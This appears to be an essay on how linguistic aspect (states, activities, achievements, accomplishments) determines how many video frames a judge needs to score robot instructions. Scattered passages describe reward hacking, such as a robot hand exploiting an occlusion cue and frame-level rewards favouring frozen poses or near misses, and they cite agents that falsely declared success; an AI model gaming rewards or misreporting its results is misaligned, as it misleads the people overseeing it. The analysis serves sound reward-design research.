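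$$x(k) = A \sin(2\pi k + \varphi) = A \sin\varphi .$$

Ten minutes of filming produces 600 pictures of a working wiper in the same place. A broken wiper stuck there would produce the same pictures, so no judge could tell from the film which wiper works.

At two pictures per second, the wiper usually appears to jump between two positions, $A\sin\varphi$ and $-A\sin\varphi$. But if filming starts when the wiper is exactly in the middle, both positions are zero, and every picture shows it in the middle, even though it is moving left in one and right in the next. Avoiding this with evenly spaced pictures requires more than two per cycle, which is the condition in the sampling theorem.

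Too few frames can also make something appear to move in a way it didn't. If a spoon circles clockwise once per second and is filmed every 0.8 seconds, it turns 288 degrees between frames, which looks the same as 72 degrees anticlockwise. The spoon therefore seems to stir in the wrong direction, at one circle every four seconds. Irregular intervals would help with the wiper by showing it in different places, but the pictures still might not reveal how fast it moves.

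Most video models take a fixed number of frames, and Mazzaglia and colleagues give 4, 8 and 16 as typical. Eight frames spread evenly over the kitchen robot's half minute are about 4.3 seconds apart. If the robot stirs one circle every two seconds, the frames must be less than one second apart to capture the motion, so eight frames can cover just under seven seconds. A judge limited to eight frames therefore gets better evidence of stirring from a six-second window than from the whole trajectory.

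The choice of frames also matters for demonstrations. *MA-ROESL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes improper frame sampling as a critical bottleneck when vision-language models help robots learn movements from videos, and it selects frames based on the motion in them.

### Knocks, blinks and flashes

Filip writes the pattern of a momentary event as $\neg p,\ p,\ \neg p$, where $\neg p$ means that $p$ is false. For a blink, $p$ is "the eyes are closed", which is false, then briefly true, then false again. A final-frame score can't show whether such an event happened, because a robot that has knocked and lowered its arm can look exactly like one that never knocked.

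Sparse frames can miss a momentary event. If a blink lasts $d$ seconds, the frames are a longer interval $\Delta$ apart, and the blink comes at a random time, the chance that a frame shows it is $d/\Delta$. A blink of 0.2 seconds has a 20% chance of appearing in a film with one frame per second. With eight frames spread over half a minute, the chance is below 5%. Even a frame that shows closed eyes isn't enough to identify a blink, since the person may be asleep. The judge also needs to see the eyes open shortly before and after.

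A short window of a recording can show either an activity or a momentary event, but it shows the event only if it includes the moment it happened. Any two seconds of a robot's stirring are enough to show that it was stirring, but a judge has to search the recording to find a knock, and has to search all of it to confirm that the robot knocked exactly once.

The frozen-pose problem is more severe for these verbs than for running. Suppose a robot is told to flash a lamp and earns 1 for every frame in which the lamp is on. A one-frame flash earns 1, while leaving the lamp on for the whole recording earns 300. Similarly, a frame-level reward for blinking is highest when the eyes stay closed, and one for knocking is highest when the knuckles stay against the door. Unlike a frozen running pose, these positions require no balance to hold.

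Repeating a momentary event produces an activity. Filip's *Lexical Aspect* gives the example "The beacon flashed for an hour", which can only mean many flashes. "Mary was knocking at my door" also normally describes several knocks. In the simple past, "Tim blinked" may refer to one blink or a series, although "Tim arrived late" refers to one arrival. In Russian, a suffix can mark a single event, so *prygnut'* means to jump once, while *prygat'* can mean to jump repeatedly. An English instruction to knock on the door doesn't specify the number of knocks, so the reward designer has to decide whether one is enough.

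Judging "keep knocking" requires a window that covers the pauses as well as the knocks. If each knock takes $d$ seconds and a new one begins every $T$ seconds, a window must last $T + d$ seconds to be certain of containing a complete knock, and $2T + d$ to be certain of containing two. For knocks of 0.3 seconds that begin one second apart, this means 1.3 and 2.3 seconds. The frames must also be close enough together to capture the movement within a knock, because a camera that takes one picture per second could show the hand drawn back from the door every time. A model may still misjudge closely spaced frames, since video-language models have failed tests with simple blinking lights.

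## Achievements and accomplishments: goals with an endpoint

An achievement or an accomplishment usually leaves a result, so the last frame of a recording is much better evidence for it than for stirring or knocking. But that frame is only evidence of a state, such as the door being open. The goal "open the door" also requires a particular agent to change the door from closed to open.

### A change takes two observations

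Filip writes the pattern of an achievement as $\neg p$, then a transition, then $p$. Dowty expressed the same idea with an operator called BECOME. For a condition $\varphi$, such as the door being open, and a very short interval from $t_0$ to $t_1$,

$$\text{BECOME}\;\varphi \text{ is true over } [t_0, t_1] \iff \varphi \text{ is false at } t_0 \text{ and true at } t_1 .$$

A single frame can't show the door both closed and open, but two frames can, and they needn't be close together. If the door is closed in one frame and open in a later one, it must have opened in between.

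Comparing the first and last frames of a recording shows whether the door switched between closed and open an odd or even number of times. If the door is in the same state in both frames, it switched an even number of times, which may be zero. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a door that nobody touched from one that the robot opened and then shut.

*InSight* (2026) presents a way for robots to acquire new skills. A model receives one image from before the robot's action and one from after it, both from the same fixed camera, and decides whether the robot completed the task. Attempts that pass become training demonstrations.

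For some instructions, what counts as success depends on the first frame. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to judge simulated kitchen robots, describes a robot that was supposed to lower the heat of a kettle. The simulator checked only whether the knob ended up in the low range. The robot had turned the knob up but kept it within that range, so it passed the check, although human judges failed it. The same final position would have been a success if the knob had started higher, so the last image alone could not show whether the robot had succeeded.

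### Four doors

In *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright used the example of opening a door to explain what an act is (the chapter is online in the Gifford Archives as *Act and Ability*). The door must be closed beforehand, because "one cannot open an open door", and it must not open "of itself". If a spring pulls the door open whenever it closes, nobody can perform the act of opening it. When both conditions hold, the agent has opened the door if it ends up open, at least for a short time.

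Suppose the kitchen robot's instruction is "open the door", and the reward compares the last image with the text "an open door".

| What happened | First frame | Last frame | Did the robot open the door? | Final-frame score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door was already open | open | open | no | high |
| The wind opened it | closed | open | no | high |
| The robot opened it, then closed it | closed | closed | yes | low |
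| The robot opened it and left it open | closed | open | yes | high |

The score matches what the robot did only in the last row.

If the door was already open, the person who gave the instruction may be happy with a robot that does nothing, but rewarding that robot causes a problem in training. If three in ten episodes start with the door open, a robot that never moves gets the full reward in those three and learns nothing about how to open a door. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* when judging a robot arm that inserted and removed gears. They counted an attempt as successful only if it began in a failed state and ended in a successful one.

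A judge that doesn't see the starting scene can also set too strict a standard. Lyu and colleagues found that a model given only the instruction to put something into a cabinet might treat closing the door as necessary for success, even if the door had been open from the start.

The first frame doesn't help show whether the wind or the robot opened the door, because the door goes from closed to open either way. A full recording helps if it shows the robot standing in a corner while the door swings. But if the robot pushes just as a gust arrives, then for von Wright, whether the robot opened the door depends on what would have happened without the robot. *Von Wright's Action Revisited* (2006) describes his notion of action as involving the present situation, how it develops under the agent's influence, and how it would develop if the agent were absent. A camera can't record that last part.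 In a simulator, researchers can restore the starting state and run it again with the same wind and the robot idle. In a real kitchen, it is easier to close the window so that the wind can't move the door.

Rerunning the scene without the robot can also give the wrong answer. Von Wright imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have been fatal. He concludes that each killed the victim. Similarly, if two robots push a door and either push would have been enough, the door still opens when one robot is removed, yet each robot opened it. His "of itself" excludes only natural causes, such as wind and springs.

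If the robot opens the door and then closes it, it has still opened the door by von Wright's definition. Ordinary English works the same way. In Filip's example "John arrived and then left", leaving doesn't cancel the arrival. Robot evaluations differ on whether the result has to last. The evaluation prompt in *WorldFailBench* (2026) counts a task as successful once the completed state has appeared, even if it later changes, though the initial state alone is not enough. *RoboJev* (2026), a model that judges robot attempts, requires the robot to have completed the instruction by the end and treats a dropped object as a failure, so it would probably count the attempt as a failure if the robot shut the door again. The better rule depends on the purpose, since opening the door briefly is enough to let the cat out but not to air the room.

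Von Wright points out that a door can also be open at the end because someone kept it open. If a robot holds a door open for a minute against a spring that would close it, the first and last frames both show an open door, as they would if the door had no spring and nobody touched it. Comparing the frames shows no change and doesn't reveal the robot's effort, even though the instruction "keep the door open" was meant to prevent a change.

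### Building a house that never gets built

Sam can be building a house and never build one, just as the robot with the dead battery was setting the table but never set it. Linguists call this the *imperfective paradox*. "Was building a house" does not entail "built a house", although "was stirring" does entail "stirred". This is a puzzle rather than a literal paradox, because it is hard to explain what makes Sam's activity *house*-building if no house ever results.

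Dowty's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, uses *inertia worlds*, which are possible courses of events that match the real one up to a given moment and then stay as similar to it as possible. Roughly, "Sam is building a house" is true now if, in every inertia world, the present moment falls within a longer period over which Sam builds a house. The sentence can therefore be true even if, in the real world, a thunderbolt stops Sam from finishing.

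Two examples challenge the appeal to what would normally happen. John can be crossing the street when a truck is centimetres away and moving too fast to stop, even though nothing about the situation suggests that he would normally reach the other side. Rebecca can be running across a minefield even if people who try don't normally get across. Terence Parsons instead distinguished between an event that is under way and one that has culminated. On this account, if Mary was drawing a circle, there was a circle she was drawing, though perhaps an incomplete one.

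The two theories suggest different ways to give partial credit. One is to estimate whether the robot is on course to finish, and the other is to measure how much of the result already exists. Suppose a robot has to stack ten plates and has placed the first five so badly off-centre that the sixth will bring the stack down. Half of the stack exists, but the robot isn't on course to complete it. Either score could be useful, but neither is evidence that the robot has stacked the plates.

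Partial credit can even favour a robot that never finishes. Lyu and colleagues trained a small judge to examine the last second of an attempt and assign a penalty to each condition of the task. For closing a door, the penalty $d$ is 0 if the door is closed, 0.3 if a narrow gap remains, and 1 if it is open. With $S = 1$ for success and $S = 0$ for failure, the reward for this one-condition task is

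$$R = \lambda S + (1 - \lambda)(1 - d),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much success counts. Take $\lambda = 0.6$ as an example. A closed door earns 1, a narrow gap earns $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$, and an open door earns 0. A robot that leaves a narrow gap every time averages 0.28. A robot that closes the door completely in one attempt out of four, and leaves it open in the others, averages only 0.25. The robot that never closes the door gets the higher reward.

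In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, robots trained with partial credit still did 2.00 points better than robots that the same judge rewarded only for success. This is plausible if most early attempts fail, because a success-only reward gives both a near miss and a complete failure zero. The risk with partial credit is that the robot stops improving once it reaches a near miss.

Language models can also treat an unfinished process as a finished one. In *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, Ma and Miyao (2026) gave seven small open models sentences such as "The carpenter was building a gazebo" and asked whether it followed that the carpenter built one. The correct answer was "unknown". Six models answered "true" for at least 94% of such sentences, and the seventh did so for 53%. When the sentence added an interruption, such as a storm that destroyed the frame before the roof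 was on, the models still answered "true" in 46% to 75% of cases.

Asking the models to imagine interruptions before answering led some to make the opposite mistake. Llama-3.1-8B stopped inferring that the carpenter had built the gazebo, but it also stopped accepting that athletes who were running had run. Larger models did much better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model made the original mistake every time, while the 32-billion-parameter model answered 91% of the unfinished cases correctly. The original mistake matters most for a judge that describes a video in words and then decides from the description, because the whole description may be "the robot was setting the table."

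Labels can also confuse the start of a change with its completion. For videos of people doing household tasks, Du and colleagues marked success at the moment when, according to existing annotations, an object's state begins to change. This makes little difference for switching on a lamp, which is almost instantaneous, but it would count a potato as peeled at the first strip. The prompt for a robot critic in *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) has a separate label for attempts that show progress, or apparent success, without establishing that the robot reached the goal.

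### Three of six potatoes

Sometimes the object shows how far the process has got. Filip sets out Krifka's explanation, which uses the example of eating an apple. Each bite removes a part of the apple, and each part of the apple corresponds to one part of the eating, so when half of the apple is gone, half of the eating is done. Verbs of consumption, destruction and creation, such as "drink", "burn" and "build", work this way.

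Peeling potatoes is similar. If the kitchen robot has to peel six potatoes and has peeled three, it has done half of the task, and one clear picture of the worktop shows this. The number six gives the task a definite end, just as the bottle does in "drink a bottle of wine", because no smaller part of a group of six potatoes is itself six potatoes. "Peel potatoes" has no definite end, so three peeled potatoes are not a fraction of that task.

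The picture shows how many potatoes are peeled, but not how many the robot peeled. If $m_0$ potatoes were already peeled at the start, $m_t$ are peeled now, and the goal is $M$, the robot's progress is

$$\frac{m_t - m_0}{M - m_0} .$$

If a robot's goal is to have six potatoes peeled and two were already peeled at the start, it has done a quarter of its task when three are peeled, not half. One prompt in *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) accounts for this by giving the model an image of the initial scene and defining it as 0% complete. Another prompt asks for a score from 1 to 5 based only on the final state, where 1 means no change relevant to the goal. But identifying a change also requires information about the starting state.

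The measure counts potatoes rather than minutes or difficulty, so if the robot leaves the knobbly ones until last, the second half will take longer than the first. Models that learn to estimate progress from recordings may track elapsed time more closely than the amount of finished work.

For some verbs, the number of actions can differ from the number of objects acted on. Filip separates verbs like "eat" from verbs like "read", "wash" and "iron", because someone can wash the same plate repeatedly but can't eat the same apple twice. Six washing actions may clean six plates or wash one plate six times. Rewarding a robot for each washing action would therefore encourage it to keep washing the nearest plate. A reward for each clean plate would avoid this problem.

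Carrying an object doesn't use it up. A robot halfway through carrying a bowl of soup still has the whole bowl in its hands. If the instruction is to carry the bowl to the table, the robot's progress is the distance it has covered.

Other goals have no such measure. Someone can be halfway through walking to the station, but as Filip notes, it is odd to say that they are halfway through arriving there. "Halfway through finding the keys" is just as odd. A robot that has searched half of the kitchen has not partly found the keys, and it might have found them immediately without searching.

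The search can still make progress. If the keys are equally likely to be in any of ten drawers, the robot should expect to open 5.5 drawers, including the one with the keys. After five empty drawers, it should expect to open three more. But if the keys are actually in a coat pocket, opening all ten drawers brings the robot no closer to them.

Rewarding the search can also give an unlucky robot more reward than a lucky one. If searching each drawer earns 0.1 and finding the keys earns 1, a robot that finds them in the first drawer gets 1.1, and one that finds them in the tenth gets 2. A robot that already knew where the keys were would get the most reward by searching that drawer last.

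### When the last frame is enough

The last frame is enough to judge an instruction if a successful trajectory and a failed one can never end in the same frame. For "open the door", this is true if the frame shows whether the door is open, the judge knows that the door starts closed, an opened door stays open, the instruction requires nothing beyond an open door, and only the robot could have opened it. An open door in the last frame then means that the robot opened it, and a closed door means that it never did, because the door would have stayed open.

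Even a published method can rely on an image that doesn't show whether the goal was met. The judge in *MALLVI* (2026), a system for controlling robot arms, receives one image of the current scene and the robot's report. Its instructions treat a task as successful if one object covers another in the image. OpenAI's robot hand exploited much the same cue when it only seemed to grasp its target.

Each of the four conditions fails for some ordinary instructions. If someone tells the robot to take a chair out of the room, a picture of five chairs shows success only if there were six before. An electric kettle that switches itself off looks the same after boiling as before, so the last frame may not show that the robot switched it on. Lyu and colleagues use six frames from the last second partly to catch brief events such as an appliance starting, but those frames would miss a kettle that clicked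 off a minute earlier. The robot's later actions can also erase a result, so the *AgentRoboCritic* prompt treats a frame taken after another action as hindsight, not as the immediate outcome of the action under review.

The last frame isn't enough to judge a goal when more than the result matters. A closed door looks the same whether the robot shut it quietly or slammed it. A rubbish bag in the outdoor bin doesn't show whether the robot took it through the back door, as instructed, or across the living-room carpet. If the robot has to press two glued pieces together for a minute but stops after ten seconds, they may look the same as if it had finished, but the joint may fail the next day.

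The order of steps is sometimes visible in the result. If the robot dries a plate and then washes it, the plate ends up wet, so a clean, dry plate is good evidence that the robot did things in the right order. In other cases, the second step can't happen until the first is done. One of *InSight*'s tasks was to twist the cap off a bottle and then pour out the contents. Two images can be enough to judge this because nothing pours from a capped bottle. But an unplugged toaster with its cover off looks the same whether the robot unplugged it before or after opening it, and only unplugging it first is safe. Ordinary handling of objects rarely leaves visible traces of its order.

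The condition about causes fails whenever someone else is around. If a robot has to clear the table and a guest takes the plates to the sink, the last frame still shows an empty table. *MALLVI*'s judge does check the robot's report of what it did, but *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents controlling robots frequently declared success despite observable failures. An agent's own report is therefore weak evidence for facts that the image leaves out, such as who moved the plates.

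### Are most instructions only about results?

Someone might object that these examples are unusual, because most people who say "put the mug in the cupboard" or "switch off the light" only care about the result. If so, a model that judges final images well would be enough for most household robots, and collecting whole videos would be a waste.

Lyu and colleagues compared automatic judges with human verdicts on 6,500 attempts at 65 basic kitchen actions, such as closing doors and turning knobs. The simulator's own checks matched the human verdicts on 69.09% of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, given only the instruction and the end of the attempt, matched them on 86.12%. Lyu and colleagues' own method matched them on 96.83%, and it also examined only the last second when deciding whether the robot had succeeded. It used the starting scene, a picture of the object and a generated picture of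 the goal only beforehand, to describe what success should look like. For these actions, the end of the recording and a good description of the goal were almost always enough to judge success.

Du and colleagues report something similar for their gears. A classifier that looked at only the first and last frames was right at least 97% of the time in familiar conditions, and adding more frames did not improve it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the human annotators had marked success frame by frame, according to whether the gear was in place. That defined success as a state, so the other frames could add little information.

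The 30 tasks in *RUIBench* give a different impression. One is inserting a graphics card, which a final image could show if the view is good enough. In Simon Says, the robot has to respond to events as they happen. Another task is to find a fake coin with a balance, where a lucky guess could end with the same coin as careful weighing. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs one at a time, the final position looks the same if the robot cheats and lifts the whole stack at once. Bai and colleagues score success from logs of the whole trajectory and check each task's constraints as well as its goal. But they chose these tasks to be demanding, so the collection doesn't show how often people give such instructions at home.

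People who ask only for a result may also care about side effects. Von Wright distinguishes the result of an act, which must occur for the act to fit its description, from its consequences. The result of opening a window is that the window is open, and a consequence may be that the room gets cold. A wide enough final image would show many unwanted consequences, such as a broken mug on the floor, but not that the robot frightened the dog on its way to the cupboard.

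The objection is therefore probably right about many short instructions to move, open or switch something, provided the other conditions hold. They usually do in a laboratory, because researchers reset the scene before each attempt and keep other people away from it. They are less reliable in a home, where a door may already be open or a guest may help with the plates. Saving the first frame as well as the last shows the starting state and adds only one image. Detecting the slammed door, the kettle that switched itself off or the guest's help requires evidence from the time between those frames.

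## How wording changes what has to be seen

A few extra words in an instruction can change how much of a recording a judge needs. Any few seconds of pushing show that the kitchen robot obeyed "push the cart". If the instruction is "push the cart to the wall", the same few seconds show only an attempt, and the judge also has to know where the cart started and stopped. Both instructions use the same verb, so a reward designer could not decide which frames to keep by looking up the verb's class.

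### The verb is one ingredient

Vendler sorted verbs, although some of his examples are longer phrases, such as "draw a circle". Verkuyl (1989), in *Aspectual Classes and Aspectual Composition*, argues that the time pattern belongs to the whole sentence and that the verb contributes only part of it. In his account, verbs such as "eat" and "lift" describe something that advances through time, unlike "hate" and "believe". Noun phrases such as "three sandwiches" specify a quantity, while plain "sandwiches" doesn't. A sentence has an endpoint only if its verb describes something that advances and its subject and object both specify a quantity.

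Adding "for hours" to a sentence shows the difference. "For hours Judith ate sandwiches" is ordinary English, but "For hours Judith ate three sandwiches" makes sense only if she ate three sandwiches over and over. In another of Verkuyl's tests, a computer that printed a paper on Saturday and on Sunday must have printed twice, while one that ran on Saturday and on Sunday may have run once, all weekend.

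Mourelatos (1978), in *Events, processes, and states*, argued that the classes apply to whole predications, such as "Mary capsized the boat", rather than to verbs on their own. On his account, events are occurrences we can count, so Mary can capsize the boat once, twice or three times. Counting is also a quick way to check an instruction. "Push the cart to the wall twice" is clear, but "push the cart twice" leaves open where one push ends and the next begins.

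A destination often gives an action an endpoint. *A Kind Introduction to Lexical and Grammatical Aspect* contrasts swimming in the lake, which has no endpoint, with swimming across it, which has one. An object can also supply an endpoint, as in "eat an apple", though "eat apples" has none. The endpoint determines when the robot is done, but whether two pictures can show the action depends on the traces it leaves. Eating apples has no endpoint, yet it leaves cores behind, so pictures of the fruit bowl before and after are good evidence of it.

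An adverb can move a verb into another class, a shift that linguists call *coercion*. "Sally knew the answer" describes a state, but "Sally suddenly knew the answer" describes the moment that state began, which makes it an achievement. In Mandarin, *gāo* means "to be tall", and adding the marker *le* gives *tā gāo-le*, "he became tall". In both examples, the added word raises the number of frames needed as evidence from one to two.

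Sometimes only context can show whether an action has an endpoint. Gantt, Glass and White (2021), in *Decomposing and Recomposing Event Structure*, point out that "I ran" has an endpoint if the listener knows that the speaker always runs the same distance, and none if the distance is irrelevant. Post, Bontempo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structured Meaning Representations with Aspect Classification*, discuss an instruction to place red blocks on a grid in a Minecraft building game. The instruction doesn't say how many blocks to place, so its wording gives no endpoint. But the players had a limited supply of red blocks, which suggests that the task ends when the blocks run out.

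### What the small words add

"For" sets a duration. Seeing the spoon circle once is enough to judge "stir the soup", but judging "stir the soup for two minutes" takes two minutes of observation, and the designer has to decide whether the robot may pause. "For" can also remove a goal's endpoint. According to *Modeling the Developmental Shift in Telicity Acquisition* (Xia, Kordjamshidi and Ke, 2026), strict readers reject "I ate an apple for an hour", while more permissive readers take it to mean the speaker ate part of the apple. On the permissive reading, a robot told to clean the oven for ten minutes has obeyed even if the oven is still dirty.

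"In" followed by a length of time sets a deadline and can add an endpoint. Post and colleagues treat "the cat walked along the fence" as a process that stopped without reaching a particular result, but "the cat walked along the fence in 2 minutes" as one that reached a result. The judge now needs to know when the time began. "In" is also ambiguous, since "be at the door in ten minutes" can mean at the ten-minute mark or at any time before it. A robot that visits the door after four minutes and then leaves satisfies only the second reading.

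"Until" joins an activity to the event that ends it. For "stir until the soup boils", the judge needs to see everything from the start to the boil, because a robot that wandered off and came back for the last few seconds would look fine at the end. Most people would also expect the robot to stop stirring once the soup boils, though the words don't strictly require it.

The word "then" in a goal means that the actions must happen in a set order. For "touch the wall, then the door", two frames can be enough, one for each contact, if the judge knows which came first. For "stir the soup, then knock on the door", the judge needs a separate sequence of frames for each action, because stirring and knocking take time to recognise.

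"Again" refers to something before the robot's action. "Close the door again" can mean that somebody closed the door earlier, or only that the door was in a closed state earlier. Either may have been true only before the recording began, in which case even the full video of the robot cannot confirm it.

"Keep" extends a condition or an activity over a period, but doesn't specify how long. The person who writes "keep the door open" has to decide when the robot may let go. "Without" adds a ban that lasts as long as the main action. Judging "carry the soup to the table without spilling" requires seeing the whole trip, but a spill during dinner afterward doesn't count.

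"Always" can cover every moment of one action, as in "always keep one hand on the ladder", or describe a habit, as in "always close the fridge". *A Kind Introduction* notes that statements of habit allow exceptions, since "Mary cycles to work" stays true if she sometimes takes the train. An instruction with "always" presumably allows none. One trajectory can show that the robot broke the fridge rule, but confirming that it follows the rule requires every trajectory in which it uses the fridge.

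### "Never spill" and "at some point touch the wall"

Let $S(t)$ mean that the robot spills soup at time $t$, and $W(t)$ that it touches the wall at time $t$. The two instructions are then

$$\text{never spill: } \forall t\, \neg S(t), \qquad \text{at some point touch the wall: } \exists t\, W(t).$$

If the goal is "don't spill the soup", one frame of soup running down the side of the pot shows that the robot failed, but only the whole trajectory can confirm that it succeeded. If the goal is "touch the wall", one frame of the robot's hand on the wall confirms success, and it takes the whole trajectory to establish failure. A judge who watches live can therefore report a spill or a touch at once, but has to wait until the end to report that there was none. Formal languages for temporal goals have an operator for each kind of goal.

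"Never touch the wall" is harder to confirm than "never spill", although the two have the same form. If the camera misses a spill, the last frame will usually still show a puddle unless the robot has wiped it up, whereas a touch usually leaves no trace.

Verkuyl describes a matching pattern in grammar, in which negating an event removes its endpoint. "She ate one sandwich for days" is odd, but "she has not eaten one single sandwich for days" is ordinary English. If she ate no sandwich all week, she ate none on Tuesday either, so the negated sentence passes Dowty's test for states. A judge therefore needs to see more to verify the negative instruction than the positive one. Two frames can confirm that the robot obeyed "open the drawer", but not that it obeyed "don't open the drawer", because it may have opened and shut the drawer between them.

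A judge's mistakes also add up over a recording. Suppose the judge mistakes steam for a spill in 1% of frames, and the mistakes are independent. A run of 300 frames without any spill passes with probability $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$, so the judge fails 95% of clean runs. If the judge sees false contact with the wall at the same rate, it passes 95% of the runs in which the robot never touched the wall. Real mistakes cluster, because neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figures would be less extreme. False contact is still the more dangerous mistake in training, because one misleading frame is enough to earn the robot the reward, such as a frame in which its hand overlaps the wall in the picture.

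### Classifying an instruction

The following steps give the least evidence that could confirm an instruction.

1. Write down what would count as obeying, including the number of objects and the place where the action ends. If the instruction has two plausible readings, write down both.
2. Set aside words such as "for", "until", "without" and "never". If the rest describes a visible condition, start with one frame.
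3. If the rest describes something happening, ask whether it leaves a visible result and whether that result is all that matters. If so, start with two frames, one before and one after. Otherwise, start with a window long enough to show the action.
4. Imagine that the robot stops halfway. If it has still obeyed, as with stirring, any part of the action will do. If not, the evidence has to include the endpoint.
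5. Put the other words back and extend the evidence to cover what they add.

The table assumes a clear view and that nobody else interferes.

| Instruction | Least evidence that the robot obeyed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Be kneeling | one frame | visible condition |
| At some point touch the wall | one frame | any moment of contact is enough |
| Open the drawer | two frames | change with a lasting result |
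| Touch the wall, then the door | two frames in a known order | one moment of contact each |
| Close the door again | two frames, plus evidence that it was closed earlier | "again" refers to the past |
| Place red blocks on the grid | two frames | ambiguous: some blocks or all of them |
| Push the cart to the wall | two frames or the whole trip | ambiguous: by any means or by pushing all the way |
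| Push the cart | a window | the result doesn't show whether the robot pushed or pulled |
| Clap your hands | a window | ambiguous: one clap or applause |
| Stir the soup for two minutes | a two-minute window | stated duration |
| Stir until the soup boils | everything from the start to the boil | no gap allowed |
| Carry the soup to the table without spilling | the whole trip | ban during the action |
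| Never spill | the whole trajectory | ban at every moment |

Ambiguity doesn't always change the amount of evidence needed. Two frames are enough to judge the red blocks instruction on either reading, but a robot that has placed two of the five blocks passes on one reading and fails on the other. Post and colleagues labelled "Clap your hands", from *The Little Prince*, both as a process that ends without a particular result and as an event that reaches its natural end when the hands meet. More video would not resolve either ambiguity, so the person who gave the instruction has to say what they meant.

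### How well people and models classify wording

Even linguists often disagree about whether a phrase has an endpoint. Xia and colleagues gave three of them 200 sentences spoken by children and parents, and asked whether "in an hour", "for an hour" or both would fit. At least two of the three agreed on 96% of the sentences, but all three agreed on only 43.5%. Most of the disagreement involved 69 sentences that raters had flagged as ambiguous. In an older collection, annotators sorted clauses into states, events with an endpoint and events without one. Gantt and colleagues calculated their agreement as 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

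Post and colleagues held eight weekly training sessions for their annotators. Two people then labelled each event independently, choosing one of six time patterns or "none". Their labels matched for 74.1% of 1,473 events, and some cases remained ambiguous after months of discussion. One reason is that the annotators saw each sentence on its own. A judge of robot behaviour also sees the scene, which may show how many red blocks there are.

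Models have matched people on one version of the task, sorting clauses by type. *A Kind Introduction* reports that the best system at the time scored 79.1 out of 100, compared with an estimated 78.6 for people. The system's score fell to 70.7 on kinds of text missing from its training data. Most verbs nearly always belong to one class, so a model can memorise the class for each verb. The result is also weak evidence about robot instructions, because the scheme puts every command, such as "Hand me the pen!", into a single class.

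GPT-5mini matched Post and colleagues' labels for 56% of the test events and Llama-3.1-8B for 31%, while a person's first attempt matched 84%. Both models are small, and the much stronger ones now available would probably do better. Xia and colleagues used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to compare how probable each sentence was with "in an hour" and with "for an hour" added. The more probable version matched the linguists' label for 70.5% of the sentences, but answering "no endpoint" every time would have scored 77%, because 154 of the 200 sentences had that label.

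Models are also better at choosing the right label than at drawing the right conclusion from it. Ma and Miyao tested whether models infer "built" from "was building". Explaining the linguistic rule in the prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on unfinished accomplishments from 2% to 36%, but Mistral-7B's only from 2% to 6%. When the sentence described an interruption, the models' accuracy averaged 46% for verbs of movement to a goal, such as crossing something, and 18% for verbs of making something, such as building.

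People make this mistake too, but less often. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) used stories containing sentences such as "Lena was running downstairs" and asked whether the final state had been reached. Language models were right 18% of the time and people 71%. A designer who uses a model to sort instructions should therefore test it on practical questions, such as whether a robot that stops halfway has obeyed, as well as on naming the classes.

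Endpoints may be harder still for models like CLIP because they were trained on image captions. *A Kind Introduction* reports that the share of verbs with an endpoint ranges from 6% to 59% across several collections of captions, and that descriptions without one are more common in almost all of them. CLIP may therefore have had less training on phrases like "to the wall".

### If the four classes are not clean

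Dowty and Filip both show that Vendler's tests give conflicting results. If the tests don't pick out four classes, it seems unwise to base decisions about cameras and rewards on them.

According to Verkuyl, part of the conflict arises because several of the tests detect deliberate action rather than a time pattern. One test is whether "deliberately" fits in the sentence, as it does in "John deliberately painted a circle". It doesn't fit in a sentence about a mummy drying out in a drought, although drying out is also a process with an endpoint.

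Verkuyl also rejects the distinction between achievements and accomplishments. By Vendler's tests, typing the letter "p" is an achievement and typing a business letter is an accomplishment. But a computer can produce a standard business letter at the press of one key, and a slow computer may take a while to display a "p". The meaning of "type" is the same in each case, so Verkuyl concludes that an event's length is not part of the verb's meaning. He keeps only states, processes and events.

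A reward designer can merge the two classes with little loss, because both require evidence from before and after the change. How long the change takes still affects how far apart the frames should be, but that duration depends more on the robot and the kitchen than on the verb.

Gantt and colleagues asked online workers plain questions about nearly 30,000 descriptions of events, such as whether the event has natural parts, whether it has a natural endpoint and how long it lasts. A statistical model then grouped the descriptions by the answers. Four groups were enough, and they resembled Vendler's classes, although activities made up of distinct movements, such as the strides of a run, ended up with the accomplishments. Some resemblance was to be expected, because the researchers had based several of the questions on features of Vendler's classes. The result is therefore better evidence that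 untrained people can answer such questions usefully than that exactly four classes exist.

To use the procedure above, a designer only needs to decide whether an instruction describes a change, whether stopping halfway would count as obeying, and whether the result stays visible. The designer can do this without choosing a class. For "clap your hands", it is enough to decide how many claps the robot must perform.

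## What a sum of per-frame scores can express

Two frames are enough to confirm "touch the wall, then the door" if their order is known. A frame-level reward scores each frame separately and adds the scores, so the total can be the same in either order. A better vision-language model would not solve this, because adding the scores can discard the order even if the model never misreads an image.

### The same frames in a different order

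For a fixed instruction, let $R(o)$ be the score of frame $o$. A trajectory with frames $o_0, o_1, \ldots, o_T$ then earns the total

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R(o_t).$$

Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the total depends only on how often each frame occurs. If frame $o$ occurs $n(o)$ times, then

$$G = \sum_{o} n(o)\, R(o),$$

and putting the frames in a different order changes none of these counts. Every reordering of the same frames therefore earns the same total, whatever the scores are. For example, a film of the kitchen robot slowly pulling a drawer open looks, when played backwards, like a film of the robot pushing it shut. The two films contain the same 300 frames, so they get the same total for "open the drawer" and the same total for "close the drawer". Averaging CLIP's image vectors over a video before comparing them with the text discards the order for the same reason.

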